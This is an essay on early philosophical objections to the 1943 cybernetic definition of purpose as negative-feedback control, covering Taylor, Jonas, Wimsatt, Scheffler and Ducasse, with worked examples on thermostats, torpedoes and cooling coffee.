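# Early Philosophical Objections to Defining Purpose by Feedback

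## The 1943 definition of purpose as behavior controlled by negative feedback

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends, as when we say that the heart beats in order to move the blood or that a cat crouches in order to catch a mouse. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a way to keep such explanations within natural science. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defined teleological behavior as purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. A system with negative feedback measures the difference between its present state and a reference state, and uses that measurement to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a house.

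The seven-page paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Philosophers soon objected that the definition is too broad, that it fails when the thing sought does not exist, and that a torpedo can serve somebody's purpose without having one of its own. Biologists and philosophers of science have since tried to repair the definition, and researchers who ask when an artificial agent has a goal have met the same difficulties.

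### The trouble with future causes

If the goal of an act is its cause, the cause comes after the effect. A cat crouches in order to catch a mouse, but it catches the mouse later, if at all. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that this was the chief reason teleology had been discredited. They thought scientists had been right to reject future causes but had also dropped the concept of purpose, which is necessary for understanding some kinds of behavior.

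Wiener (1961) recalls in *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, that he and Bigelow came to the subject during the war while working on the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to fire at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Because a person usually pointed the gun and another person flew the plane, the two men needed an account of how people carry out voluntary movements. They concluded that feedback was an essential part of such movements. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes. We will the act of picking it up, and the movement then proceeds so that the amount by which we have not yet picked it up shrinks at each stage. This requires the nervous system to receive some report, conscious or not, of the amount remaining.

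Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the gun predictor was not a success. Engineers had long used feedback devices such as governors on steam engines and thermostats in houses. The new step was to apply the same analysis to animals and to human intention.

### Behavior seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by separating any object, in thought, from its surroundings. The object's output is any change it produces in those surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it in any manner. What they call the behavioristic method examines the output and its relation to the input, and leaves out the object's structure and inner organization. They contrast this with a functional method, which mainly studies the inside of the object and treats its dealings with its surroundings as incidental.

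Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow considered only external behavior because animals and machines are very different inside. Organisms consist largely of colloids and proteins, and machines of metal. A television receiver of the period built up its picture by scanning one point after another, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel. But a machine and an animal that both home in on a light may behave alike, so the same terms can describe both. A definition of purpose based on this method cannot refer to anything inside the object, such as a plan or a stored setting.

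"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth, Wiener, and Bigelow admit that this definition is too broad to be useful until adjectives narrow it, which they add in the rest of their scheme.

### The classification

They first separate active from passive behavior. In active behavior, the object is the source of the output energy, even if it took in and stored that energy earlier. A thrown object behaves passively because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird also behaves passively because it steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

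Active behavior may be purposeful or purposeless. It is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. When a torpedo hits a ship, the correlation is simply that both are in the same place at the same moment. Three machines serve to show what falls outside:

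- A roulette wheel, whose makers design it precisely so that it has no goal.
- A clock, which has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but whose movement has no final condition toward which it strives.
- A gun, which people use for definite purposes but can also fire at random, so that reaching a goal is no part of how the gun itself performs.

A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful", and engineers had coined the word servomechanism for machines of this kind. The clock is a poor example of purposeless behavior, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow label "random", because a clock's behavior is not random. They still needed to class it as purposeless because they wanted to deny the common view that every machine is purposeful simply because somebody built it for something. The distinction between active and passive behavior also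 soon caused problems. Nahas (2025) notes in *Organisms as Agents* that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme in 1950 to make room for behavior that is purposeful and passive, such as the movement of a compass.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change the movement. A machine may likewise be set to hit a luminous object although it cannot sense light. The paper calls such behavior purposeful but non-teleological. Behavior is teleological when signals from the goal guide it along the way, and it then copes much better with a moving goal.

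The definition requires negative feedback, which opposes the output whenever the output would go past the goal. Engineers also use the word "feedback" for positive feedback, in which part of an amplifier's output returns as input with the same sign and adds to the signal. Positive feedback does not correct the output.

Finally, teleological behavior may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts but shows no sign of predicting a moving source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, much as a gunner fires ahead of a plane. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction, because the cat predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. The senses limit prediction.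 For example, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only information about distance. The nervous system probably limits prediction too, and the paper suggests, without experimental evidence, that rats and dogs stop at low orders while humans can reach quite high ones.

Each division in Rosenblueth, Wiener, and Bigelow's classification of behavior picks out one feature that they found interesting, and they say that other divisions would do as well. They preferred this classification because it gave purpose a place and applied to both organisms and machines.

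### Feedback that corrects and feedback that overshoots

A small calculation shows what negative feedback does, and how it can go wrong. Suppose a machine measures its distance from a target, moves by some multiple of that distance in the direction of the target, and then measures again. Call the multiple the gain, *g*, and the error after *n* steps *e*ₙ. Then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *g* × *e*ₙ = (1 − *g*) × *e*ₙ

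With a gain of 0.5, the machine closes half of the remaining distance with each correction. With a gain of 2.5, it moves two and a half times as far as it should, passes the target, and then overshoots again in the opposite direction.

| Step | Error with gain 0.5 | Error with gain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.0625 |

The minus sign means the machine has passed the target. In this simple setup the error dies away for any gain between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2 the machine overshoots every time, but by less and less. At exactly 2 it swings back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow. Other machines have different limits. Wiener puts the greatest safe strength of feedback at 1 for a machine that only delays its input by a fixed time. He also uses the engineer L. A. MacColl's example of a ship steered by gyrocompass,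 which takes two feedbacks to stabilize.

The right-hand column represents the machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe in words. The machine chases a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger stimulus from the other side, overshoots again by more, and misses. They say that the feedback here has become positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. The first line of the calculation shows roughly how this can happen. Of the 2.5 units the machine travels, the first removes the old error and the other 1.5 create a new one, because the machine does not measure the error again until it has stopped.

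A patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, behaves similarly. He seems normal at rest, but when he is asked to carry a glass of water from the table to his mouth, the glass swings more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. By Wiener's account, the mathematics came first. He and Bigelow then asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot and oscillate when they tried to do something like pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener compares it with tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis in which damage to the spinal cord cuts off the sense of where the limbs are. A patient with tabes dorsalis watches his legs as he walks and falls over if blindfolded. He has too little feedback, while the feedback of a patient with purpose tremor is out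 of proportion.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This was a good hypothesis for physiologists, and Wiener called the tremor a most significant confirmation. The tremor confirms that some voluntary movement depends on feedback, which is a different claim from saying that having a purpose consists in feedback. The patient with the glass is a rather awkward case for the second claim. His movement never reaches its final condition, and the paper itself describes his feedback as no longer negative, yet it still attributes to him a purpose that goes unfulfilled.

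### What became of the future cause

Later writers usually credit the 1943 paper with explaining purpose without a future cause. A homing torpedo, for example, steers by the signals it is receiving, and the later hit causes none of the steering. According to "The Engineering of Purpose", a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, the paper replaced the future cause with present causes that have present effects and act in a circle.

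"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposefulness, as it defines the term, "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and recommends a study of purpose that avoids problems of causality altogether. Nahas weighs several readings of this. If Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had circular causation in mind, it is strange that they said this of purposeful behavior in general, which includes the snake's strike, where there is no circular causation. They may have meant that talk of purpose only describes. Nahas thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the functional study of an object's inside and purposes to the study of its behavior, so that a purpose is not a cause, future or otherwise. The paper's last sentence supports this reading, since it assigns causality to functional relationships and teleology to behavior. If so, the definition only marks out a class of behavior.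 It classifies the torpedo's course as teleological, but leaves open whether the torpedo turns *because* turning leads to the target.

The Harvard philosopher Perry had identified this gap in 1917. His *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* examined a thesis nearly identical to the one of 1943, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In what he called compensatory adjustment, a system responds to a disturbance so that the two together return it to its earlier state. A house with a thermostat qualifies because it counteracts the cold, whereas a candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind only because the gust has stopped. Perry also described preparatory adjustment, in which the response begins before the disturbance arrives, as when a bird flies south at the first autumn chill. This comes close to the predictive behavior of 1943.

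Perry declined to call behavior controlled by negative feedback purpose in the full sense. He wrote the pattern as *E* + *R* = *C*, where the environment's action and the system's response add up to a constant. The environment varies, and the response follows from it by a rule. A furnace lights because the room has cooled, and saying that it lights because lighting will warm the room adds nothing. He argued that the second explanation would hold only if the response depended on its having that result. He saw no absolute objection to using the word "purpose" for thermostats, but preferred to keep it for behavior that can be modified. Nahas recounts that in later papers Perry tied purpose to learning, where an animal tries one action after another and keeps the one that succeeds.

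Perry belonged to a circle of American philosophers and psychologists who wanted to define purpose by observable behavior without reducing behavior to reflexes. Edwin Holt, his colleague at Harvard, imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side, each driving the fin on the opposite side. With only one spot and one fin, the creature turns in circles, but with two of each it swims toward the light. Holt held that it then behaves with reference to something in its environment, which was all he required for purpose. Wiener attended courses by both men between 1911 and 1913, but Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced him limited and circumstantial. Wiener also criticized behaviorists, writing to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1942 that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior". The 1943 paper goes beyond Perry's, mainly in its account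 of overshooting and the orders of prediction, but it does not answer Perry's doubt about "because".

### Two weak places in the text

Critics found two passages in the 1943 paper easy to attack. In one, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contradict themselves. They write that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they introduce a class of purposeful behavior without feedback. Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses, so that every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal to start it, while only teleological acts have signals that go on correcting them. This reading fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not the machine that is aimed at a lamp and cannot sense light, because no signal from the lamp reaches it. A single signal at the start is also not negative feedback as the paper defines it, because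 no error is measured during the act. The simplest repair is to drop the sentence, but the three would then have to explain why the blind machine is purposeful when the gun is not. Both senses also treat the goal as an outside object that sends signals, which is a difficulty when someone is looking for a thing that does not exist.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but does not say who does the interpreting or what would make an interpretation wrong. The paper calls this definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but defends the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. It argues that when we drink from a glass, we select a purpose and the muscles follow, and that this is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. An experimenter who stimulates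 the motor areas of the brain sets off movements without setting off a purpose, which the paper gives as the reason such experiments had failed to explain voluntary action. This may well be true of people, but there is no such evidence for a torpedo. The argument also relies on our awareness when we act and on brain activity, while the paper's behavioristic method leaves out an object's inner organization.

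Negative feedback only partly supplies the precision that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hoped it would bring to "purposeful". They define teleological behavior by the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Until someone has settled on the goal there is no error to measure, so the vagueness of the first definition carries over into the second. One could settle the goal of a thermostat by opening it and reading the setting on the dial, but that goes beyond observing its behavior. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticized the looseness of these terms and argued that the definition was far too wide. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that there seemed to be little in their paper to which he did not object.

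## The objection that almost anything counts as purposeful

People may find the 1943 definition too wide for either of two reasons. The first is that "purposeful" seems to fit every process that reaches an end state. Coffee left on a table cools to room temperature, so perhaps reaching that temperature was its goal. The second is that the narrower word "teleological" fits simple mechanisms such as thermostats.

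If the objection about coffee is right, the definition fails by the standard Rosenblueth and colleagues set for it. They wanted to sort behavior into kinds, and they named the roulette wheel, the clock and the gun as things without goals, so a definition of purpose that fits everything would defeat their aim. The objection about thermostats cannot show the same failure, because Rosenblueth and colleagues meant their terms to cover machines. A thermostat is a counterexample only for someone who has a separate reason to think that thermostats lack purposes.

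### Taylor's first paper

In 1950, seven years after the paper appeared, Taylor published comments criticizing it and examining its basic terms. He explains that the paper had gained an importance few people could have foreseen in 1943, because cybernetics had since developed and Wiener's book had found readers well outside the sciences. Wiener had also written in that book that he and Rosenblueth regarded the paper as the program for a large body of experimental work.

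He found "behavior" too broad. If behavior is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a boulder does when a stream flows past it. The 1943 paper also describes behavior as any modification of an object that an observer can detect from outside. Rózsahegyi (1969) quotes this version as the definition in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal". The stream hardly modifies the boulder, so this wording nearly excludes it. Including the boulder would matter little anyway, since it supplies no energy and its behavior is therefore passive. But the term "behavior" excludes almost nothing, so all the narrowing has to come from the later terms.

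One of those later terms, "correlation," comes from the phrase "definite correlation" in the definition of a goal. Taylor points out that the 1943 paper uses the word only once and never defines it. He distinguishes two ordinary senses. In the loose sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. In the strict sense, there is a constant relationship between *kinds* of things, as between the two hands of a clock. Taylor thinks Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow probably meant the loose sense, in which every object is always correlated with every other object. A cup three meters from a door is correlated with the door, and adding "definite" does not exclude this case, because three meters is a definite distance.

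Taylor adds that the strict sense would not have altered their argument. It would, however, have narrowed their definition somewhat. It would exclude a stone that happens to roll to a stop against a particular tree, because the stone stands in no constant relationship to trees. It would not exclude the coffee, because every cup of coffee that stands long enough reaches the temperature of its room.

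Taylor also objected to the claim that a system may reach a "final condition". The cup of coffee shows how the loose terms combine:

1. The coffee's temperature changes, so the coffee behaves.
2. The heat it gives off comes from its own store, so its behavior is active.
3. It ends at the same temperature as the room, which is a definite correlation with another object.
4. An observer may interpret the cooling as directed to that condition, because the definition sets no limit on what an observer may interpret in this way.

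So the coffee's cooling counts as purposeful, as do a candle burning down and a firework going off. Someone could object to the fourth step by insisting that the coffee is not really "directed to" anything. Most readers would probably say this, but the definition was supposed to explain what "directed to" means.

The requirement that purposeful behavior be active was the only condition that excluded much, including the thrown stone. Rosenblueth and Wiener weakened it in 1950 by counting the compass as purposeful. They then needed another reason to say that a stone rolling to the bottom of a valley has no goal.

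Taylor and his opponents also disagreed about the difference between a vague term and a general one, which matters here because the 1943 paper had called its own definition of purposeful behavior vague. A vague word, such as "bald", has unclear borderline cases, and one can cure the vagueness by drawing the border more exactly. But "purposeful", as defined in 1943, applies quite clearly to the coffee. The word is too general, and drawing its border more exactly would not exclude the coffee.

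### A stopped clock and a car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. By Rózsahegyi's account, they held that a final condition is a goal only if it belongs to the organization of the thing that behaves, so that nobody can analyze how the thing works without referring to the goal. When a wall clock stops at eleven, its hands reach a final position, but that position doesn't help explain how the clock ran. Likewise, the target that somebody fires a pistol at doesn't help explain how the pistol works. A target-seeking torpedo is different, because nobody can explain why it turned left without mentioning where the ship was.

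This improves on the 1943 account because an observer can now test for purpose by asking whether the end state helps explain what happened on the way there. The test correctly counts the torpedo as purposeful and the clock as not purposeful.

The coffee also passes this test. By Newton's law of cooling, a warm object loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings. Suppose the coffee starts 40 degrees above room temperature and that difference halves every ten minutes. It goes from 40 to 20, 10, 5 and so on, just as the error shrinks in a target-seeking machine with a gain of 0.5. We cannot calculate any of the coffee's steps without the temperature of the room, which is its end state. So the end state is as useful in analysing the coffee as it is in analysing the machine.

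Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that the machine contains a device that measures the difference and the coffee does not. That is true and important, but it is a fact about internal structure, which their method was supposed to ignore. They must either consider internal structure after all or find an experiment that distinguishes the machine from the coffee by outward behavior alone.

The best-known example in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply addresses a different issue. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", and they ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the example at the head of the chapter.

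This is a good answer to the complaint about thermostats. If we call the driven car's behavior purposeful because of how it follows the man, we should say the same of the automatic car that follows him in the same way. An opponent has to say that the purpose belonged to the driver and was never in the car's movements. Some critics did say this, but it requires an argument about drivers, and pointing out that the second car is a machine isn't enough.

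One weakness of the example is that how alike the two cars seem depends on how long we watch them. They might be indistinguishable over a few hundred meters of road, but over a week the human driver might lose his temper, change his mind, or wait outside the man's house. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that a more complicated machine would do these things too. Perhaps it would, but then the example supports only the claim that some possible machine, not the torpedo, has purposes like ours.

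The car example does not answer the complaint about coffee, because the car's purpose is given at the start of the story. A car with failed brakes that happened to be rolling toward the man might take exactly the same path for a while. If the man stepped aside, the rolling car would go straight on and the pursuing car would turn, so an observer could tell them apart without opening the hood. But this test detects behavior guided along the way by signals from the man, which the 1943 paper calls teleological, so it does not answer the objection to the wider term "purposeful".

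Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor never said what he meant by purpose, and that this weakened his criticisms. In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted the omission but denied that it weakened them. He was right about the coffee example, since one can show that a definition covers everything without offering a rival definition. But saying that thermostats have no purposes does require some idea of what a purpose is.

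### Jonas on where things stop

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that "final condition" can only mean the condition in which motion stops, because reading "final" as "aimed at" would define purpose in terms of purpose. On his reading, death would be the goal of life, since every animal's behavior ends there, and maximum entropy would be the goal of everything. Entropy measures, roughly, how evenly energy has spread out, and an isolated system tends toward a state in which its energy has spread as far as it can and nothing further happens.

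The example of death is a more serious problem for the definition than the example of coffee. An animal eats, hides and keeps warm, and nearly all of this delays its death. Yet on Jonas's reading, the definition makes death the goal of the animal's behavior as a whole.

The 1943 paper had excluded the clock on the ground that its movement has no final condition. Jonas objected that clocks run down, so if a final condition is simply where motion stops, a clock has one. He added that a planet circling its star has none, but would acquire one if it fell into the star. Whether something has a goal would then depend on whether it eventually stops, which has no obvious connection with purpose.

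Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 test partly answers this objection. Knowing when an animal will die does not help us understand why it is eating now, and knowing when a clock stopped does not help us understand how it ran. The test therefore correctly rules out death as the purpose of the eating and stopping as the purpose of the clock's running.

But the test does not fix a problem that Jonas had found with the wording. Several of the best examples of goal-directed machines never reach a final condition in any sense. A thermostat may keep a house at 20 degrees all winter without ever finishing. Rózsahegyi notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed "negative" goals as well as positive ones, so a machine sensitive to light might have the goal of avoiding light. There is no particular place where such a machine has finished avoiding it. "Final" is the wrong word for the goal in these cases, because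 the goal is a condition that the machine maintains.

We could revise the definition so that a goal is a condition to which a system returns after a disturbance. A thermostat would then have a goal, and death would no longer count as one, since a dead animal does not in any meaningful sense return to being dead if disturbed. But a cup of coffee would still have the goal of reaching room temperature, because it cools again if we warm it, much as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after someone pushes it.

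### Pulled by a force or steered by a signal

Jonas's third case is the most helpful because it suggests that the coffee lacks a signal to steer by. He compared the target-seeking torpedo with one that magnetic attraction draws to its target. From a distance they might look the same, since both move toward the ship and change course if it moves. Jonas conceded that steering by a signal differs from being pulled by a force, but he denied that the difference gives the torpedo a purpose of its own.

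The difference is where the energy comes from. A ship's iron hull pulls a magnetic torpedo toward it directly. With a sound-seeking torpedo, the noise from the ship's propellers affects a microphone, the microphone controls a rudder, and the torpedo's own motor moves it. Similarly, a thermostat's sensor needs very little energy to switch on a furnace, which heats the house by burning fuel. When coffee cools, by contrast, the temperature difference that we would have to call the signal also drives the heat out.

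Because the signal does not itself move the machine, the builder can choose how the machine responds to it. Holt's imaginary creature swims toward light because each light-sensitive spot drives the fin on the opposite side. If each spot drove the fin on its own side, the creature would turn away. Rózsahegyi makes the same point about a ship with a powered rudder. The equipment compares a voltage representing how far the wheel has turned with one representing the rudder's position, and the amplified difference moves the rudder. The same equipment could respond to the same landmarks by holding the ship at an angle to its course. She argues that the automaton's inner structure gives the signals their meaning. The builder has no such choice with a magnet in the nose of a torpedo, because an iron hull attracts either pole.

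There is a good reply to the complaint about coffee, at least for the word "teleological". The word should apply only to behavior in which a signal from the goal controls energy from another source and keeps correcting the behavior. The sound-seeking torpedo and the cat meet this condition, but coffee, rolling stones, planets and magnetic torpedoes do not.

Rosenblueth and Wiener were in a good position to say this, because their test for active behavior, which is based on where the output energy comes from, distinguishes Jonas's two torpedoes even for an observer who never looks inside. They would have done better to leave out the compass needle, which the earth's magnetic field simply turns, because counting it as purposeful lost them much of this advantage.

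The wider word "purposeful" is harder to defend. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted it to include the snake that strikes too fast to correct itself, so they could require only a single signal at the start. A mousetrap also meets that condition, since a light touch releases the energy stored in its spring. They might have accepted the mousetrap, but they also counted the machine that hits a lamp without sensing it, and that machine receives no signal. Requiring a signal would exclude this machine, while dropping the requirement would leave them with no answer to the coffee example.

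### Whether there is a feedback loop at all

The defense of "teleological" depends on there being a fact about which systems contain feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. The philosophers Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler had mainly attacked the 1943 paper's black-box method, which ignores what is inside an object, and its use of the word "teleological". Wimsatt argued that whether a system contains feedback depends on how we divide it into parts.

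A feedback loop needs at least two parts that affect each other. If we divide a heated house into a thermostat, a furnace and the air in the rooms, there is a loop, because the furnace warms the air and the air acts on the thermostat. If we treat the whole house as one part, the weather is the input, a steady indoor temperature is the output, and we see no loop.

Whether the coffee has a feedback loop also depends on how we divide the scene. It has none if we treat it as one thing in a room. If we divide the scene into the cup and the layer of air around it, the cup warms the air and the warm air slows the cup's cooling. This fits the paraphrase of negative feedback in a note to Taylor's paper, in which the effects of an object's behavior act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. Taylor thought that this expressed the same idea as the 1943 wording, but it is considerably wider.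 Rosenblueth and colleagues required that a margin of error, measured from a goal, control the behavior. The warm air opposes the cooling at every stage, but it plays no part in keeping the coffee from cooling below room temperature, which could not happen anyway.

Water clocks are an even neater case, since clocks were supposed to be purposeless. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, the first documented feedback device was part of a clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, made in the third century BC. Water runs faster out of a full vessel than out of a nearly empty one, so he needed to keep the level constant. His device worked much like a modern toilet tank, where a float opens a valve as the water falls and closes it as the tank refills. The clock as a whole has no final condition and no goal, but the vessel and its valve have a goal, which is a certain level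 of water.

Engineers have a simple piece of mathematics that shows both how far Wimsatt's point goes and where it stops. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by *A*, and a wire carries a fraction *β* of the output back, where the amplifier subtracts it from the input *x*. The output *y* is then

*y* = *A* × (*x* − *βy*), which gives *y* = *x* × *A* / (1 + *Aβ*)

With *A* = 10,000 and *β* = 0.01, the output is about 99 times the input. An amplifier with no return wire and a gain of 99 would give the same result. Someone who measured only the input and output on a given day might be unable to tell which amplifier had feedback.

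The two amplifiers behave differently as their components age. If *A* falls by half, to 5,000, the amplifier with feedback still multiplies its input by about 98, while a simple amplifier that loses half its strength multiplies it by only 49.5. This is why Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built amplifiers in 1927 with far more amplification than he needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it. The telephone company wanted them for cables on the ocean floor, where vacuum tubes might have to work for twenty years without maintenance.

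The return wire is therefore a real part of the amplifier, with an effect that Black could measure, even if we choose to describe the amplifier as a single box. Wimsatt's argument does show that a definition that uses feedback needs an account of which divisions into parts are the right ones, and a method that ignores inner organization cannot give one. An engineer can consult a circuit diagram of the amplifier, but there is no such diagram of the cat. In a later paper on how the properties of a whole depend on its parts, Wimsatt writes that evolved systems in particular may need to be divided into parts in several complementary ways. If an activity involved feedback under one division of an animal but not under another equally good one, the 1943 definition would not settle whether the activity was teleological. I do not count the coffee as such a case, because dividing it into cup and air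 produces a loop but no measurement of error.

### If thermostats count

Even the repaired definition, with signals and a sensible division into parts, covers toilet tanks. It also covers several other machines that *The Engineering of Purpose* describes, such as the fantail that kept English and Scottish windmills facing the wind in the eighteenth century and the governor that James Watt invented in 1788. The governor has two spinning metal balls that move apart as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's supply of steam.

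I do not think the apparent absurdity of saying that a toilet tank has a goal proves much. The goal is only a water level, and the claim sounds strange partly because we expect anything with goals to have many of them and to care about some. Rosenblueth and Wiener never claimed that the tank cares. They used an old word for a kind of behavior they found in both animals and machines, and if they are clear about how they use it, the toilet tank is not a counterexample.

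The complaint about thermostats has more force against a different claim, that feedback explains purpose in people. According to *Purpose, feedback and homeostasis* (1987), a study of the controversy in psychology, the debate turned to this claim in the 1950s, when psychologists and philosophers asked whether negative feedback and homeostatic mechanisms, which keep a condition such as body temperature steady, really explain how people and animals adapt. If a person and a thermostat both have feedback, feedback cannot be what distinguishes the person, and anyone who thinks there is a distinction has to explain it another way. Perry had already done so when he kept the word "purpose" for behavior that learning can modify.

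In *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics* (1950), the American philosophers C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff proposed an alternative that tied purpose to choice. A thing may have a function without having a purpose. It has a purpose only if it can behave in different ways in the same surroundings and still bring about the same kind of result. A thermostat in a cold house can only switch on the furnace, while a person there can get warm by lighting a fire, putting on a coat or going to bed.

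This separates people from thermostats, as most people would want. Ackoff kept to the approach, and his 1972 book with Fred Emery, *On Purposeful Systems*, builds purposefulness from function and choice. Ackoff and Emery suspected that philosophers had stopped arguing about purpose out of "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions". Simon (1976) quotes the remark at the start of his own attempt, *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*.

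A thermostat can meet the new condition too. Suppose a house has a gas furnace and an electric heater, and the thermostat turns on one of them at random whenever the temperature falls. It then behaves in different ways in the same surroundings and brings about the same result. Anyone who thought the ordinary thermostat had no purpose will surely think the same of this one. Churchman and Ackoff could answer that picking at random is not choosing, but they would then have to say what choosing is without mentioning purposes.

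## The objection from goals that do not exist

The objection so far has been that the 1943 definition includes too much. In his 1950 rejoinder, Taylor added that it also excludes behavior that plainly has a goal. Scheffler took up this point in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) and in a 1963 book. People look for things that are somewhere else, and sometimes for things that do not exist. A woman may search every drawer in her house for a ring that went down the drain last week, and scientists have hunted for chemical elements that turned out not to exist. Scheffler's 1963 example, which Tugby (2024) discusses in *The property of goal-directedness*, is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges.

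This objection is more serious than the complaint about thermostats, because people can get used to saying that a toilet tank has a goal but will never accept that the woman has none.

### The argument and its weak premise

Suppose the cat's mousehole is empty. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On the 1943 definition, a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event.
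2. Behavior is teleological only if signals from the goal guide it along the way.
3. A correlation is a relation, and a relation holds only between things that exist.
4. A thing that does not exist sends no signals, and a thing that is somewhere else usually sends none that arrive.
5. People and animals pursue things that are absent or do not exist.
6. So the definition implies that such behavior has no goal, and that no feedback from a goal controls it.
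7. But such behavior does have a goal, so the definition is wrong.

This difficulty of the missing goal-object differs from ordinary failure, in which there is a mouse and it gets away.

Premise 3 is true, but it supports the objection less than it seems to. Rosenblueth and colleagues required only that an observer may interpret the behavior as directed to a condition in which the correlation would hold, not that the correlation actually hold. A torpedo heading for a ship has not met it yet, and never will if it misses. If behavior can be directed at a meeting that never takes place, perhaps it can also be directed at a meeting with something that isn't there.

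This reply depends entirely on the words "directed to", which the definition does not explain, as the example of the cup of coffee showed. If one observer interprets the cat as directed to a mouse in the empty hole and another interprets it as directed to a small dragon, nothing in the definition makes the second observer wrong.

Premise 4 has no such escape, since a signal has to come from somewhere. Rosenblueth and colleagues could not avoid the problem by classing the search for the ring with the snake's strike, as purposeful behavior without feedback. Signals from the drawers, though not from the ring, correct the woman's behavior the whole time, as she looks at what she has moved, remembers which drawers she has finished, and goes on to the next one.

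The class without feedback has the same problem. It includes the machine that cannot sense light but is aimed at a lamp. If someone removes the lamp before the machine arrives, the machine makes exactly the same movements. It would be strange to say that these movements have a goal only when the lamp is there.

The 1943 definition was meant for machines as well as animals, so a machine is a fair test case. If the sound-seeking torpedo is fired into a sea with no ship in it, it runs until its fuel is gone. It has no target to reach and no sound to follow, so on a strict reading its run is neither purposeful nor teleological. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues called such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", and an intrinsic feature should not depend on whether a ship is there. They could answer that a torpedo in an empty sea is only *capable* of purposeful behavior. That answer is consistent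 for a torpedo, but nobody would say that the woman is only capable of purposeful behavior.

Suppose the torpedo instead turns toward and hits a decoy, a device that makes the noise of a ship's propellers. The signals came from the decoy and the torpedo ended up there, so by the 1943 definition the decoy was the goal and the run was a success. The navy that fired the torpedo would say that the decoy had fooled it. So the definition gives the torpedo no goal in the empty sea, and what looks like the wrong goal when there is a decoy.

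### Belief and desire

In the rejoinder, Taylor also gave his own account of purpose, which his first paper had lacked. He proposed that purposive behavior involves a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, and he credited the philosopher C. J. Ducasse with suggesting this analysis.

In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), Ducasse reached his version of the objection by asking what an explanation is. To explain a fact, he held, is to offer a hypothesis from which the fact follows under a known law of the form "if X, then Y". Shaking an apple tree, for example, explains why the apples fell. Many laws instead have the form "only if X, then Y", and these do not explain X. A plant will live only if it has moisture, but its later survival does not explain why the soil is moist now. The survival hasn't happened yet, and in any case it depends on the moisture rather than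 producing it.

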